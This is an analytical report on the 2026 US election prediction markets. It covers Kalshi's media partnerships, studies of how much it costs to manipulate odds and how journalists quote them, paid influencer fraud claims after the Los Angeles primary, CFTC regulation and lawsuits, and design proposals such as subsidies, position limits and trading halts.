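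Vincent complains that the financial terms of these partnerships are opaque. CNBC has disclosed more than most. It states in some articles that its relationship with Kalshi includes "customer acquisition and a minority investment". Rupar and Legum (2026), in *How Kalshi infects the news*, take this to mean that CNBC earns money for each viewer who becomes a Kalshi customer and gains if the exchange's value rises. They also found that CNBC wrote about Kalshi at least 22 times without disclosing the relationship. Zhang (2026), in *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage*, reports that CBS calls Kalshi its "prediction market sponsor".

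These ties give networks a reason to quote odds often, though they don't show that anyone chose a misleading price. Between December 2025 and early July 2026, Rupar and Legum counted 115 CNN segments featuring Kalshi and 58 CNBC articles that did little more than report that a Kalshi market existed.

Some journalists covering these odds misread them. In January, a CNN host said that a 43% price on Trump acquiring part of Greenland meant "a lot of people made bets", but five traders could produce the same price. On the day of the Los Angeles primary, CNBC reported in a headline that traders said Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt would advance. Kalshi had Pratt at 64% for second place, so the headline left out about a one-in-three chance that he would fail.

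### Which price moves get quoted

To find out which price moves reach the news, Ibrahim and Zaki matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned a prediction market. A program picked out sentences that mentioned both a market and a probability, and a language model judged which ones quoted a market's odds and from which contract. They found 1,582 quotations and could link 918 to a specific market. Two people independently checked 303 of the model's positive answers and agreed with nearly all, but that check can't show how many quotations the model missed.

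They then found 44,976 price moves of at least five points backed by one-sided trading, meaning net buying or selling in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. For each market, they compared weeks with and without such a move by the share of articles on the market's question that quoted its odds. That share was about 33% higher after a move, and about 46% higher in politics. When they randomly shuffled which weeks counted as having a move, a difference that large appeared in about one in a thousand shuffles. The pattern held in both years for politics, sports, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, culture or weather.

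The design shows only an association. A debate or a court ruling can prompt traders to buy and reporters to write at the same time. To allow for this, Ibrahim and Zaki compared the markets that moved with others on the same topic in the same week that didn't, and journalists were still more likely to quote the markets that had moved. But a ruling that affects one contract more than the others on its topic would produce the same result. Also, about a quarter of first quotations came on the same day as the move and may have preceded it. Without same-day quotations, the increase falls to 27%.

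Ibrahim and Zaki found that the strongest predictor of whether journalists quoted a market was how prominent it already was, measured by its earlier dollar volume. They had expected the size of the move to matter most. An increase of one standard deviation in prominence raised the odds of a quotation within three days by about 84%, compared with about 17% for the same increase in the size of the move.

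### What a quotation costs

Ibrahim and Zaki combine the two halves of the problem in what they call an epistemic-leverage index:

index = median cost of a five-point move / share of moves that journalists cite within seven days

For politics, the median cost was $15,766 and the citation rate was 3.47%. Dividing the cost by the rate gives an index of about $455,000. The index ranged from $293,000 for culture to $5.58 million for sports. Ibrahim and Zaki also split the moves into fifths by how often people had already traded the contract.

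| Prominence of the market | Median cost of five points | Cited within seven days | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

The cost and the citation rate rise almost proportionally, so the index stays between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million. In the least prominent fifth of markets, someone would have to push prices about 180 times to get one quotation, compared with about 14 times in the most prominent fifth. Ibrahim and Zaki infer that obscure contracts are not the main danger, because almost no journalists look at them. They worry more about the few prominent markets that newsrooms already quote, since a campaign or a government could afford a seven-figure sum.

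The stability is less certain than it appears in the table, because only about 18 of the 3,247 moves in the bottom fifth led to a quotation. The index there could plausibly be anywhere from about $535,000 to $2.4 million.

The index also counts the whole sum traded, although Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that the buyer's true cost is only a fraction of it. Someone who spends $15,766 pushing a correct 50-cent price to 55 cents has an expected loss of about $750. Dividing that loss by the same citation rate gives about $22,000 per quotation instead of $455,000. Reselling soon afterwards roughly doubles the loss but frees the money for the next push, so the buyer doesn't need $455,000 at once. Reselling is easiest in the busy markets that journalists quote, because a thin contract may have few bids.

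Other traders also tend to correct busy markets sooner, which helps the public. The index counts any quotation within seven days of the move, whatever price the journalist quoted, and 58% of first quotations came more than a day after the move. By then a pushed presidential price may well have returned to its earlier level, while on Manifold about three-quarters of the average push remained after a week. Journalists quote obscure contracts less often, but those quotations are more likely to give the distorted price.

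Live graphics remove much of that protection, because a manipulated price has to last only as long as the broadcast. In December 2025, Free Systems calculated that a trader could raise the last traded price of JD Vance's 2028 contract on Kalshi from 30 to 33 cents for a little more than $30,000. The newsletter's author, who takes consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, expected other traders to reverse the move immediately, possibly before a presenter could discuss it.

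### Whether obscure contracts are the smaller danger

Ibrahim and Zaki's inference is reasonable for written news in 2024 and 2025, but there are reasons to doubt that it holds for local races in 2026. Even the least prominent fifth of their markets was busier than most House contracts, and exchanges listed most of the small congressional markets after the study ended. The study also leaves out Kalshi, because Ibrahim and Zaki could trace only 13 quotations in the articles to a Kalshi contract. Kalshi has since partnered with CNN, CNBC, Fox and CBS, and partner outlets supplied only 17 of the 630 first quotations whose source Ibrahim and Zaki could classify.

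A larger gap is that the study counts only news articles, leaving out posts on X, fundraising emails and most of what people see on television. In the index, the citation rate depends on journalists, but candidates can publicize their own odds by posting a chart. A candidate who does this pays only to move the price, and moving it five points cost $100 or less in most of the small congressional markets.

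The index also gives every quotation the same weight. A national article about Senate control does little for a candidate in a House primary, who needs to reach a few thousand party members and perhaps a dozen donors, and could do so with one local story. Vincent warns that Kalshi's local contracts often trade only a few hundred dollars and that local newsrooms may mistake the prices for a signal from the community.

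There is no well-documented case of someone moving the odds on a House contract and winning useful coverage from it. National odds are probably still the bigger danger to public opinion as a whole, because so many people see them. In a particular primary, though, a cheap move in the odds that the candidate publicises may influence voters more than an expensive one in a market they don't associate with the race.

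### Fraud claims after the Los Angeles primary

Published odds can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. Before the June 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles, both exchanges favoured Pratt for second place, which would have put him in the November runoff. He led Nithya Raman when counting began, but California's mail ballots arrive late, take longer to verify and tend to favour Democrats.

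Gizmodo's *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (2026) describes the moment that caused the trouble, when Pratt led Raman 28.2% to 24.9% in the count but Polymarket gave Raman a 95% chance of advancing and Pratt 6%. The traders were right, but anyone who mistook the odds for vote shares, or didn't know how California counts votes, could take the odds as a sign that someone had already fixed the result.

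Some of Pratt's supporters on X treated his earlier lead in the markets as evidence that he should have advanced, and others treated his falling price as evidence that the election was being stolen. David Freeman, who has 1.7 million followers under the name Gunther Eagleman, shared a Kalshi chart and asked whether California was "cheating to get Spencer Pratt out". Trump called the election rigged. Pratt's earlier odds were probably too high, but his falling price was accurate, so better forecasting would have weakened only the argument based on his earlier lead.

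Freeman's post carried a "paid partnership" label, as did several others. NPR, citing two former employees, reports that the exchanges offered creators as much as $500 a post. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, argued that influencers on such contracts are better off alleging fraud than admitting the market was wrong, because they keep both their audience and their sponsor.

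On 5 June, Kalshi asked for several posts to be deleted, according to Semafor's *Kalshi asks paid influencers to delete posts on LA mayoral election*. Three days later, Kalshi confirmed that affiliates could no longer question the integrity of an election. Polymarket removed the paid label from two creators' posts but didn't ask anyone to delete anything. It had no specific ban on false election claims, but said that denying a result would break its general rule against misleading information.

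The problem continued after June. Democratic senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner wrote in a letter to both companies, released in August, that millions of people had seen the June posts before the companies acted, and that some of the same accounts were still posting misinformation as paid partners (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026). In July, paid accounts shared charts of the falling odds on the SAVE Act, an elections bill that Trump supports, with comments that cast doubt on US elections. The senators have a political interest in the subject, but they attached images of many of the posts.

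They also asked whether influencers could bet on the markets they promoted. If so, an influencer could run the buy, publish and sell scheme with the exchange paying for the publicity. They did not allege in the letter that anyone had done this.

*Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an October memo in which Kalshi set limits on what its partners may say. Partners may not question the accuracy of an official vote count or an official ruling on the election. Kalshi will end its partnership with anyone who alleges without evidence that a result was rigged. The memo directly addresses the Los Angeles posts, but it binds only people Kalshi pays. Its quoted terms cover claims about counting, so under them a partner could still present the price of a thinly traded contract as proof of momentum.

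### Whether published odds change votes

Published odds could affect an election in two opposite ways. Voters may move towards a candidate who seems to be winning, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect, or supporters of a safe-looking favourite may not bother to vote. Most of the relevant experiments changed people's beliefs about how close a race was, without using market prices.

Free Systems summarises three studies of whether news of a close race raises turnout. After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in an exact tie, Enos and Fowler told randomly chosen voters before the rerun that a single vote had decided the previous election, and turnout barely changed. In large field experiments, Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results. The voters revised their beliefs about the race, but turnout again barely changed. In Swiss referendums, well-publicised close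 polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points. If news of an exact tie hardly affects turnout, moving a market price from 50% to 55% probably affects it even less.

Vincent cites a 2020 study by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, which found that win probabilities calculated from polls could lower turnout by making the result seem more certain than it was. Market prices take the same form, so the finding may apply to them too. The effect would matter most when odds are lopsided. Jared DeMarinis, Maryland's elections chief, told The Straits Times that he worries about such odds, but he offered no evidence that this had happened.

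A small effect on turnout rarely changes who wins. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and 1% of her supporters stay at home because of misleading odds. Her lead falls from 4 points to about 3.5. The same effect could have reversed the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, which David Crowley won by half a point. Market odds had implied that he had little chance, but nobody can tell whether they reduced his vote.

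Primaries are also where these experiments are least informative. Voters in a general election mostly follow their party, but in a primary they choose among candidates from the same party and may look for whoever seems viable. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen that the risk of a false impression of momentum is greatest early in a primary, when several candidates are competing to become the main choice of one group of voters. Those races often have the most thinly traded contracts.

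The evidence on donations is weaker still. Swalwell's use of his odds suggests he thought they would impress people, but not that they brought in money. In its court case against Kalshi, the CFTC argued that odds could affect fundraising, morale and turnout. The federal appeals court in Washington found too little concrete evidence to keep the contracts off the market while the case continued. It added that proof of campaigns urging supporters to buy contracts could change its view. In the Berlin email, a German party did urge this, but that was 25 years before the ruling.

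## What regulation changes

In 2024, the appeals court in Washington let Kalshi's election contracts trade, leaving the CFTC to police a market it had tried to block. In a licensed market, the regulator can identify traders and punish them. This oversight does little to make it more expensive to move the price of a thinly traded contract, and it leaves outsiders with less to examine than they have on Polymarket's offshore site.

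### Three legal positions

The venues fall into three legal groups.

| | Exchange licensed by the CFTC (Kalshi, Polymarket US) | Offshore venue (Polymarket) | Research or play-money market (Iowa, Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The exchange or a broker verifies each customer | Users can open wallets without proving who they are | Iowa registers its traders; Manifold asks only for an account |
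| Surveillance | The exchange must monitor trading and keep records for the CFTC | The company decides; outsiders run their own analyses | The operator watches informally |
| Position limits | The exchange sets limits or reporting levels where they are "necessary and appropriate" | Hard to enforce on someone with several wallets | $500 per account at Iowa; a play-money balance at Manifold |
| Who can be punished | Traders, by the exchange; anyone who manipulates, by the CFTC or prosecutors | Accounts, by the company; people only if investigators can identify them | Account holders, who can lose their accounts |
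| What outsiders can see | Prices and trades, but not who made them | Every trade by every wallet, but not the wallet's owner | Each user's bets on Manifold; prices at Iowa |

The duties in the licensed column come from the core principles, a list of conditions in the Commodity Exchange Act that every designated contract market must meet. They make each exchange the first enforcer of the rules in its own market. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets in February 2026, after one exchange had closed two inside-information cases against its own members. Kalshi used the same kind of private discipline when it fined the Minnesota candidate $539 for trading on his own primary.

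Position limits stop a rich trader from dominating a large contract, but they protect thin markets less. In most of the small congressional markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined, $100 moved the price by five cents or more. Even Iowa's $500 cap would let a trader spend five times that much.

Outsiders can audit trades on a public blockchain without knowing who made them. Dai and colleagues found 821 Polymarket wallets whose trading looked like manipulation, but they could not name the owners. Investigators can sometimes trace a wallet to an account on a cryptocurrency exchange that checks identities, but they usually need a legal order, which academics can't get. Kalshi knows who owns every account on its platform, but outsiders had to rely on the company's claim that the million-dollar purchase of Spencer Pratt contracts moved the odds for only nine seconds. Manipulators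 are therefore less likely to be punished on Polymarket than on Kalshi, even though outsiders can study Polymarket's trades more easily.

The legal position of research markets comes from a promise CFTC staff made in the early 1990s not to recommend enforcement action against the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small-stakes exchange. PredictIt opened under a similar no-action letter. Manifold uses play money, so a false price there doesn't cost anyone cash, though it can still mislead readers.

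### What the law asks of a licensed exchange

Until 2000, an exchange had to persuade the CFTC that a new futures contract served the public interest before anyone could trade it. Congress then dropped the requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Under a process called self-certification, an exchange can now certify that a contract complies with the law and list it without CFTC review, usually on the next business day. Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

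The CFTC can still object after a contract is listed, but by then people may be holding it. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) points out that a contract can trade before the agency decides that it was never in the public interest. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading during the review. The exchange refused, and the agency eventually dropped the matter.

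The exchange's certification covers a core principle that it will list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC's guidance on this principle deals mostly with whether the settlement source is reliable and whether a trader could distort it. By that test, a contract on the margin in a safe House seat looks sound because it settles on an official vote count, while a contract on whether a senator will use a certain word looks weak. The principle sets no minimum market depth, so a contract can satisfy it even if $100 moves the price by five points. The duty therefore protects the payout much better than the published probability.

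The Act also forbids traders from manipulating the price of a swap, the legal category in which the CFTC places event contracts. Under the traditional test, the CFTC must prove that a trader could influence the price, intended to make it artificial, and succeeded. To prove attempted manipulation, it needs to show only the intent and a step towards carrying it out. Neither offence requires a profit, so a propagandist who buys at a loss to make a candidate look strong also breaks the law.

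Intent to manipulate is hard to prove. Rothschild and Sethi had data on every trade that Trader B made on Intrade in 2012 and still could not rule out that the trader sincerely believed in the bets. The CFTC can demand emails and bank records, which would help, but it would first need a reason to look at the trader. It would also have to show that the price was artificial, which is difficult for a contract on a House primary that trades on only one exchange.

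### Would a fabricated poll break the law?

The Act covers false statements as well as trades. Section 6(c)(1) forbids deception in connection with a swap or a futures contract. The manipulation it prohibits includes sending false or misleading reports about "market information or conditions" that tend to affect a commodity's price, if the sender knows they are false or recklessly disregards that possibility. A separate criminal provision makes knowingly sending such a report a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

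The easiest case to prosecute is a trader who buys contracts, publishes an invented poll and sells to people who believe it. That trader has used a lie to cheat others, and it makes little difference that the lie was about voters rather than, say, a wheat harvest.

A faker who never trades is a harder case. Median Strategies admitted to inventing its numbers, and its author denied that anyone had bet on the races, so knowledge is not in doubt but the link to the market is. A defence lawyer could raise at least three objections:

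- **A poll describes voters, not a market.** An election has no price apart from the contracts on it. The CFTC could answer that the Act's definition of a commodity is very wide. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the text of its June proposal, says that it takes in practically everything except onions and box-office receipts.
- **The poll had no connection with any contract.** Courts have read the similar words of securities law to cover public falsehoods that investors could be expected to rely on, even when the speaker doesn't trade, and the CFTC has said it will be guided by those decisions. A fake company press release fits that description well. A poll sent to political reporters, with no mention of a market, fits it less well.
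- **Political speech has constitutional protection.** In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and held that falsity alone does not strip speech of protection. It treated fraud differently, which again favours prosecuting the faker who trades.

The nearest precedents are cases from the early 2000s, when the CFTC and prosecutors pursued natural gas traders who had reported invented trades to the publishers of price indexes. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld the criminal provision against a constitutional challenge. Like the pollsters, the gas traders gave false numbers to a trusted compiler. But they were reporting prices, which are market information however the law is read, and their employers held positions that the index could affect.

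As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a charge under either provision over a fabricated election poll. The lack of a charge over Median is unsurprising, since Kalshi found no trades on the races in its author's account. A prosecutor looking for a test case would probably wait for someone who fabricated a poll while holding a profitable position.

The ban requires knowledge or recklessness, so people who repeat a fake in good faith, such as Karen Bass's campaign and the aggregators that accepted Wedgewood's polls, are mostly safe. Exchanges have also posted false reports themselves. An exchange that posts an invented report about a subject on which it lists contracts has an obvious connection with the market, so the dispute would be about whether it was reckless or merely careless.

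An exchange can discipline only its members. Kalshi cannot penalize someone who publishes a false report on a website but has no Kalshi account, even if its rules prohibit doing so.

### How election contracts became legal

The CFTC licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. In 2010 Congress added the "special rule," which lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract that is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity illegal under federal or state law, or something similar. In 2011 the CFTC went further than the statute and adopted Rule 40.11, which bans contracts on the listed activities outright.

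Elections aren't on the list, so the CFTC had to fit them under one of the headings. In 2012 it rejected political contracts from Nadex, formerly HedgeStreet. In 2023 it rejected Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It argued that buying one amounts to staking money on an election, which is gaming and which many states prohibit. It also found that the contracts had little use for hedging and could undermine the integrity of elections.

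Kalshi sued, and the case depended on the meaning of the word "involve". The CFTC argued that a contract involved gaming if trading it was like gambling. Kalshi argued that the word referred to the underlying event, so a contract on a football game would involve gaming but one on control of the Senate would not. In September 2024 the federal district court in Washington agreed with Kalshi, holding that the contracts involved elections, politics and party control rather than gaming. The CFTC appealed but failed to get the ruling suspended, and the contracts went on sale before the presidential election.

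The CFTC had also proposed a rule that defined gaming to include election contracts. It gave up both the appeal and the proposal after the change of administration. The appeal ended in May 2025, according to Mayer Brown, and in February 2026 the agency formally withdrew the proposal, originally published on 10 June 2024, in a Federal Register notice (CFTC 2026). The contracts are legal because the judge held that the statute gave the CFTC no power to consider whether they harm the public. No court found that election odds are hard to manipulate.

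### The CFTC's steps in 2026

For most of 2026 the CFTC issued warnings and proposals, and it adopted its main rules only after the midterms.

| Date | What the CFTC did | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Issued an advisory on contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and asked for comments on possible rules | Guidance; comments closed on 30 April |
| 10 June | Proposed how it would decide which event contracts to prohibit | Led to the rule of 4 December |
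| September | Warned about contracts on what people say or do | Warning, not a rule |
| October | Took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition of a swap, and proposed to write event contracts into it | Sportsbook rule effective on publication; the other is a proposal |
| 23 November | Adopted a rule on reporting data about event contracts | Applies from 29 January 2027 |
| 3 December | Proposed limits on advertising, paid promotion and bonuses | Open for comment for 60 days after publication |
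| 4 December | Adopted the rule on public-interest reviews | Takes effect 60 days after publication, so not before February 2027 |

The March advisory and the September warning come closest to addressing settlement manipulation. The law firm Katten connects the advisory with the core principle on manipulation, which already bound the exchanges. The September warning raised the same concern about contracts that one person can decide by saying a word or dropping out of a race. An exchange that ignores a warning risks trouble later, but the warning doesn't take the contract off the market.

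The November rule should help investigators most. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC describes the rule as an "alternate framework" for fully collateralised event contracts, whose traders put up the whole stake in advance. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that it brings event contracts under the reporting system for futures and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. The identity data matters when customers trade through a broker such as Robinhood, because the exchange doesn't always know them directly. The names will go to the exchange and the regulator, so outsiders will still be unable to connect one trade with another. Futures reporting also concentrates on large positions. If the thresholds for event contracts work the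 same way, a $100 attempt to move the price of a turnout contract will fall well below them.

Gayed (2026) writes in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the 226-page December 3 proposal would restrict advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds, and funding by credit card. The ban on undisclosed promotion would have done little about the fraud claims after the Los Angeles primary, because David Freeman's post carried a "paid partnership" label. The ban would still let an exchange pay for a misleading post if it disclosed the payment. The general limits on advertising might cover such posts, depending on the final text.

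The final rule of 4 December adopts Kalshi's reading of the special rule. A contract involves a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity, and even then the CFTC must judge whether the particular contract is contrary to the public interest. This replaces the flat ban of 2011. An election result doesn't happen in any of the listed activities, and the June proposal defined gaming to cover sport but not elections. According to LexBlog, the proposal placed the results of elections and other political events outside the special rule.

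The June proposal listed a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement criteria, and leaks of inside information as reasons for prohibiting a contract. All three can arise in thin political markets. But the CFTC considers those reasons only after it has found that a contract involves a listed activity. A contract on turnout in a safe House seat does not involve one, so however easy it is to manipulate, the CFTC has to rely on the core principle and its guidance about settlement.

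The June proposal called war contracts "highly likely" to be contrary to the public interest, so a US exchange that listed one like the Myrnohrad junction contract could expect the CFTC to prohibit it. Polymarket listed that contract offshore, where the rule does not apply. KPMG expects that a later rule may deal with blockchain-based markets.

### The case for federal oversight, and the objections

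The CFTC argues that Congress created it in 1974 to replace differing state rules with one national system, and that prediction markets need one too. It adds that event contracts produce useful forecasts and let businesses insure against political risks. It also weighs whether a ban would push traders to less regulated markets abroad.

The last argument is the strongest one about manipulation. Polymarket's offshore site never fully kept Americans out. In 2024 it took in most of the money bet on the presidential race and its odds were widely reported, but the CFTC had no trader records for it. Closing the licensed venues would remove the only ones where the regulator can identify who placed a suspicious order, while news outlets could still report the offshore odds.

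It is a weaker argument for the CFTC's light approach, because an agency can license a venue and still review contracts before they trade. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets complains that exchanges catch offenders only after the fact. Self-certification lends her complaint some support, since exchanges certify their own contracts as safe and earn fees on every contract they add. The new reporting rule will let the CFTC examine trades sooner, but still only after they happen.

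The states object to federal control itself. In a letter of 27 July 2026, the Ohio Attorney General (2026), writing for Ohio and 43 other states, told the CFTC that its June proposal was arbitrary and exceeded its authority. State gambling regulators have tried to stop the exchanges from offering contracts without state licences. The exchanges have fought them in court, and the CFTC has joined some of those cases on the exchanges' side and sued states itself. The CFTC supports its position with a 2026 decision by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in a case between Kalshi and New Jersey, but the dispute continues elsewhere. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the October proposal as an attempt to put sports, politics and culture contracts beyond the reach of the states.

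These lawsuits are mainly about sports contracts, which reportedly make up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume, but they could also decide what happens to political contracts. If the states win, those that prohibit betting on elections could try to shut down political contracts within their borders. The exchanges would then lose some of the traders who now correct prices, and any surviving contracts would probably be more thinly traded. Neither side has emphasized this effect, since the states are suing over gambling law, not over whether odds mislead the public.

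Some of the opposition to the June proposal is commercial. *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* (Marquez, 2026) reports fierce resistance from gaming and financial interests, and casinos and sportsbooks compete with Kalshi for the same customers. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments against other evidence, as with the exchanges' claims, though it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

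The emphasis on sport also shapes the rules. The June proposal looked more favourably on a sports contract if the sport had a governing body that polices cheating and the exchange had agreed to share information with that body. Polling has no equivalent. FiftyPlusOne and The New York Times turned Median away after asking a few questions, but nobody requires an exchange to consult them or to tell traders when an aggregator has rejected a poll.

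### Are licensed venues harder to manipulate?

In 2025, the political scientists Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang made the broadest comparison, studying more than 2,500 political markets on Iowa, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices of identical contracts differed between exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the last two weeks, when trading volume was highest.

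Kalshi, the licensed exchange, ranked above the offshore one, but PredictIt ranked above both. PredictIt had the tightest betting limits, then $850 per trader on each contract, and operated without a full licence. The ranking therefore doesn't support the idea that licensing makes prices accurate. It doesn't show that caps do either, because the venues listed different questions, and a venue with many lopsided races will look more accurate than one with close races. Kalshi had also only just begun to offer election contracts.

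Clinton and Huang measured accuracy, and a price can be wrong without manipulation, as David Crowley's apparently was in Wisconsin. A venue's prices could also be accurate on average and still be easy to manipulate in the few contracts that somebody cares about.

Price differences between identical contracts are better evidence because the question is the same. But a gap shows only that at least one price is wrong. It can open because someone pushed one price, or because the two sites have different customers and money moves slowly between them. The second explanation accounted for some of the gap between Intrade and Betfair in 2012. It also applies to Kalshi and Polymarket's offshore site, since Polymarket bars Americans from the offshore site.

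A known shock that hits both venues at once helps to separate these explanations. Median's fake poll is one of the few such shocks available. After the poll, Bass's price rose less on Kalshi than on Polymarket. That fits the view that the licensed venue is less susceptible to misinformation, but the evidence comes from one poll in one race.

Other comparisons fail because data are available for only one side. Sirolly and colleagues' method of detecting wash trading follows individual wallets, and Kalshi doesn't publish account-level trades. Wash trading is probably rarer on Kalshi, where traders pay fees and have to give their names, but nobody outside the company can measure it. Counts of punished traders are misleading because they make insider trading look more common on Kalshi. Kalshi has announced more cases against political insiders than Polymarket's offshore site has, most likely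 because Kalshi knows who its customers are.

Both exchanges show their order books, so outside researchers could compare depth without private data by recording what it costs to move the same House contract by five points on each site at the same hour. That would show which exchange's prices are cheaper to move, but not how long the change lasts. To find that out, someone would have to move prices on purpose, as Rasooly and Rozzi did on Manifold. On Kalshi, buying contracts in order to move the price is close to what the manipulation ban describes, so a cautious university lawyer would probably reject the experiment.

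## Design changes that could make manipulation harder

Most proposals for making political contracts harder to manipulate are supported only by argument, because researchers can't easily test them by pushing prices on a licensed exchange. The best test so far comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. The proposals also address different attacks. For example, a deep order book makes a price expensive to push but doesn't help when a contract settles based on a false map.

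### Paying for depth

If a contract is cheap to push because few people have placed orders, someone can pay for the missing depth. The sponsor might be the exchange, a foundation or a newspaper that wants to quote the odds. The LMSR, the formula in which *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price, suits this purpose because it limits the sponsor's loss. At settlement, the sponsor has collected what traders paid in and owes $1 on each winning contract. The difference simplifies to:

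sponsor's loss = *b* × ln(final price of the winning side / its opening price)

A price can't exceed 100%, so a two-outcome market that opens at 50% costs the sponsor at most *b* × ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. The sponsor loses that much only if traders have pushed the winning side's price to 100% before the contract settles. If they left it at 80%, the sponsor loses 0.47*b*. If they left it below 50%, the sponsor makes a profit.

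The table compares two levels of subsidy for a two-candidate House primary. The last row assumes that a manipulator buys "Yes" until the price rises from 20% to 90%, then gets the contract falsely settled as "Yes".

| | *b* = $1,000 | *b* = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's maximum loss | $693 | $13,863 |
| Sum for a push from 50% to 55% | $105 | $2,107 |
| Manipulator's expected loss on that push | $5 | $100 |
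| Expected profit for a trader who reverses it | $5 | $100 |
| Manipulator's profit from a false settlement | $1,504 | $30,082 |

With the larger subsidy, the sponsor risks an extra $13,170 but adds only $95 to the manipulator's expected loss. The subsidy does more to raise the cash a manipulator needs, which would stop a candidate's friend with a few hundred dollars but not a campaign. It also gives other traders more reason to correct the price. A trader who already follows the race might tie up $1,900 for an expected profit of $100 but would hardly bother for $5.

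The opening price also matters. If a safe seat opens at 50%, the subsidy goes to whoever first buys the obvious favourite. If it opens at 95% and that is the right price, the sponsor of the larger market would lose about $4,000 on average, although the loss could reach nearly $60,000 if the long shot won.

Subsidising one contract on the winner of each of the 470 House and Senate seats contested in 2026 would have risked at most $6.5 million, if every contract opened at 50%. The same subsidy for all 21,000 congressional markets would have risked about $291 million, more than the $220 million that people had bet on them by the end of September, so a sponsor would have to choose a few contracts per race.

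Depth also lets a manipulator make larger trades, as the last row of the table shows. In a thin contract, a manipulator can't buy enough to make a false settlement worthwhile. In the deeper one, the manipulator makes about $30,100, of which $18,300 comes from traders who had correctly bought "No" as the price fell from 50% to 20% and $11,800 from the sponsor. Subsidies are therefore much safer for contracts that settle on a vote count than for contracts on what a senator will say.

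Nobody appears to have tested whether subsidies make political markets harder to manipulate by subsidising some at random and then trying to move prices in all of them. Kalshi already pays for some market depth through its incentive programmes, which the CFTC now examines more closely. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, describe a staff letter of 12 August that criticises exchanges' filings on such programmes for event contracts.

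### Position limits

A cap on how much one trader can hold would have stopped Trader B on Intrade, but it does little to protect a thin contract. With *b* at $1,000, one person spending $850, PredictIt's old maximum, could still push the price from 50% to 79%. With *b* at $20,000, the same $850 would push it only to 52%. The limit would have to be below $105 to prevent a five-point push in the thinner market, and few people would research a race for a stake that small.

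The limit also restrains the traders who would correct the price. If a candidate's supporter recruits nine friends and each of the ten bets $850, reversing their effect on the price may take about ten more traders, who all have to notice it on their own. A party can email its members, as the Free Democrats did in Berlin, but people who merely think a price is wrong have no mailing list, so limits favour organised groups over rich individuals.

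Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trade sizes or budgets in election markets as a precaution, if the venue can enforce the limits. They note that much of the early evidence for the accuracy of prediction markets comes from Iowa and PredictIt, which allowed only small stakes. Kalshi announced within days of winning its court case in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million, so the older evidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of its largest contracts.

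PredictIt raised its betting limit and removed its cap on the number of traders at the same time in 2025, so its experience can't serve as a test of either change alone.

### Halts and auctions

Exchanges could also slow trading down when a price jumps. Free Systems proposes automatic pauses after abrupt moves in thin markets and, when a price looks artificial, a halt followed by a call auction. In a call auction, the exchange collects orders for a set time and then fills as many as it can at a single price.

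In the House primary order book used earlier, sellers offered 500 contracts at prices from 51 to 54 cents, and a buyer could take them all at once for $263.50. Suppose the exchange instead sends any order that would move the price by more than three points into a ten-minute auction. If no one else places an order, the auction clears at 54 cents, and the buyer pays $270 and succeeds in pushing up the price. If one trader who thinks the contract is worth 50 cents offers another 500 at 51, the auction clears at 51 cents.

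The pause helps only if such a trader arrives in time. For a contract with eight regular traders, a ten-minute pause in the middle of the night is probably too short.

Halts look most useful against false reports that somebody can quickly deny. If a forged statement announced that a candidate had withdrawn, her campaign could correct it during the pause. Halts look much less useful against fake polls. After Median's poll, the price of Karen Bass's contract on Kalshi rose about 3 cents over four days, too little to trigger a halt under any sensible rule.

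Past price pushes don't offer much support for trading halts either. George W. Bush's price fell 44 points in October 2004 and recovered within minutes without a halt. Free Systems describes a similar episode on 23 October 2012, when a large order lifted Romney's price on Intrade from just under 41 cents to nearly 49 and the price soon fell back. Trader B did more lasting damage on Election Day by holding the price still, which wouldn't have triggered a halt rule based on sharp moves.

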